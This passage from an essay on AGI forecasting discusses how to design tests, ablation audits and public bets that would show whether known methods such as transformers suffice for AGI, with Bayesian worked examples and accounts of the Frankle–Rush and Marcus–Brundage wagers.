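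The questions would have to be new each time without becoming harder. Sarma and colleagues suggest tests that change every month, programs that generate questions as the test runs, and private questions with strict limits on access. They want organisations outside the laboratories to run the tests. Long tasks make this expensive. In March 2026 a researcher at METR warned, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that colleagues might struggle to create software tasks that could measure the true time horizons of agents through the end of the year. METR did publish results on much longer tasks in November. But if the limit appeared only on projects lasting several months, evaluators would have to pay people for months of work to establish the human baseline.

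A fair test of a rival architecture against the transformer would give both the same compute, data and tuning effort, and repeat the comparison at several model sizes. If the rival did better, the first AGI would probably use something other than a transformer. That result would not show that AGI needed the rival, unless a transformer would require more compute than the world could supply.

The auditors could turn that last point into a rule by agreeing in advance that an idea counts as necessary if reaching the same ability without it would take, say, a thousand times more compute. They would then remove one idea at a time from the finished system's recipe, retrain smaller versions, and estimate how much more compute the system would need without it. Tests on smaller versions could underestimate ideas that work best at scale, and removing ideas one at a time can also be misleading. If two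 methods of continual learning each work well enough without the other, removing either would do no harm, and both would look unnecessary even though AGI needed one of them. The auditors would therefore also have to remove related ideas together.

### How far one result should move an opinion

Under Bayes' rule, how much an observation should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely the observation is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. All the numbers here are illustrative.

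Take someone who starts at even odds that known methods suffice, as Hassabis roughly does. A group of employers then runs the job test, with a deadline at the end of 2029 and a published list of permitted methods. She thinks the chance that a system passes is 0.6 if known methods suffice for AGI, because the work might take longer than that. If they don't suffice, she puts the chance at 0.1, because a system might learn these jobs and still lack something else. If a system passes, the probability that known methods suffice becomes

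P(suffice | pass) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 86%

If every system fails, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.9, and her estimate falls to 0.20 / 0.65, or about 31%. A pass would raise her estimate by 36 points, while a failure would lower it by only 19. If the systems also failed two more independent tests with the same probabilities, her estimate would drop to about 17% and then to 8%. Real failures are rarely independent, though. If three systems all fail because they lose track of their notes, the second and third failures provide little new evidence.

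The calculation also shows how much vague definitions weaken the test. Without a list of permitted methods, developers could pass by using a new method and calling it a refinement. She might then give a pass a 0.5 chance even if known methods didn't suffice. A pass would raise her estimate only to 0.30 / 0.55, or about 55%, so a test that could have nearly settled her opinion would barely change it.

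People who start far apart would still disagree, but less. If Ana began at 80% and Ben at 20%, and both accepted the figures of 0.6 and 0.1, a pass would move Ana to 96% and Ben to 60%. Getting them to accept those figures before the test would be harder, because Ben might think that learning a few jobs is much easier than AGI.

### The wager on transformers

Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that transformers would still be the dominant architecture on 1 January 2027. The code for the bet's web page, *transformers-bet* (2022), dates from March 2022. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* quotes the terms, under which Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" has the best results on most benchmarked natural language processing tasks.

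Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, asked Rush about the wager seven months after it began. Rush had become interested in S4, an early state-space model. He had also given a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and concluded that their core structure had not changed in any important way and that code written in 2017 would still look much the same. He took the other side of the bet partly because he was optimistic that someone in a small laboratory could find something radically different.

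But he already expected to lose. He said that training a very large model takes years of planning, so developers avoid risky changes to the architecture. Chip makers then build hardware to suit the transformer, which makes alternatives even harder to explore. He described the bet as being as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

The terms leave some cases open. Rush wasn't sure whether a diffusion model built from transformer blocks would count as a transformer, and said he would have to discuss it with Frankle. According to a Manifold trader who asked Rush, a mixture of experts counts as long as the experts are transformers. Traders have also discussed hybrids such as Jamba, but their answer isn't a ruling from either bettor. These open cases matter more now that Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 rely on layers other than ordinary attention.

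Forecasts differ widely. Manifold's traders gave Frankle's side 64% in April 2026, while 19 forecasters gave 98% to almost the same statement in October 2025 in Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024). Frankle's side should be easier to win because the phrase "Transformer-like" is loose, so the traders may have given it a lower probability because they worry about how hybrids will be judged. They also bet with play money, so they have little reason to correct a wrong price.

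Frankle looks likely to win under any ordinary reading. Every leading model with a published design still includes attention. But closed models such as Astra have the best results on many tests, and outsiders can only presume that they are transformers too.

A win for Frankle would show that nothing displaced the transformer in almost five years. It would be weak evidence about whether transformers can reach AGI, and by Rush's own explanation, caution and hardware could have kept a better design from replacing them. It also wouldn't show that those years produced no fundamental ideas, since reasoning training arrived during the wager and changed what models could do without affecting who was winning. A win for Rush would show that the field can replace its main architecture quickly, but someone could still argue that the old one would have been good enough.

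### The bet on ten tasks

The other prominent commitment is about abilities. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had recently left OpenAI when he and Marcus agreed on their terms on 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything or giving away the ending.
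2. Answer questions about the plot, characters and motives of a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
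7. Write Pulitzer-quality books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries that shift a paradigm.
10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

The AI must write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries with little or no human involvement. A later clarification suggests testing the proof task on 20 papers from different areas, with success on all 20. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

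A panel that both men accept will judge the results, which may take months. The judges will assess whether a task is feasible at a modest cost, suggested in the terms as about a million dollars of compute and ten person-weeks of work per task. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

Brundage wins only if AI succeeds at eight of the ten tasks, so even if it does everything else on the list, it must also manage at least one of Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays or Nobel-quality discoveries. Few people could do any of those three, which makes the threshold harder than it sounds. Brundage could therefore lose the bet even if a system did most office work well.

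Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, with the money going to charity. In an ordinary bet, Brundage would need to be at least 91% confident of winning to expect to break even. But both men later pledged to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only which charities receive the money. They also warn readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds, which reflect Brundage's.

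The early evidence favoured Marcus. He predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* judged him correct, crediting AI with perhaps the reading task. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance of winning, but that figure is too old to be a good guide to his chances now. Systems have since learned unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3 and worked on famous problems in mathematics, both relevant to the tasks about games and discovery. Brundage has until the end of 2027 before the panel can rule against him.

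Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. This gives them a shared test for AGI, one of the two disputed terms, but they didn't restrict the methods. If Brundage won because someone discovered a new architecture in 2027, Marcus could say he had been right that one was needed. Marcus could also win because novels and screenplays improve slowly, and known methods might still reach AGI in 2032. The result will therefore be better evidence about the speed of progress than about whether progress needs new ideas.

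The outcome of a bet like this can depend as much on which tasks are chosen as on whose theory is right. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu made an earlier bet that AI would progress slowly, using milestones such as a robot washing dishes and a self-driving Tesla that rarely made major mistakes. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them wrote that they would very probably lose. He said he had overestimated how long AI would take and had chosen the milestones carelessly. Simply extending existing trends would have shown that they were likely to lose.

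### A bet on methods and abilities together

McGrew forecasts that nothing new and fundamental will have appeared by 2035. In contrast, *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Sutton as saying that large language models won't represent the leading edge of AI "for more than a decade". Both forecasts are about methods, but neither man has said who would judge the outcome or how to classify a system that is only partly a language model.

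A better bet would name both the permitted methods, as Frankle and Rush tried to do in their bet, and the required abilities, as Marcus and Brundage did in theirs. For example, two people could bet on whether, by the end of 2030, a system built only with methods on the 2026 list will learn at least eight of ten office jobs as well as a typical recruit does in six months. They would choose the jobs now and let auditors inspect the system's training in confidence. If the system passed, people who think continual learning needs a new method would have to give up that claim. If it failed, and a system that added one method from outside the list passed at the same cost, supporters of the execution view would have to explain why that method wasn't the missing idea.
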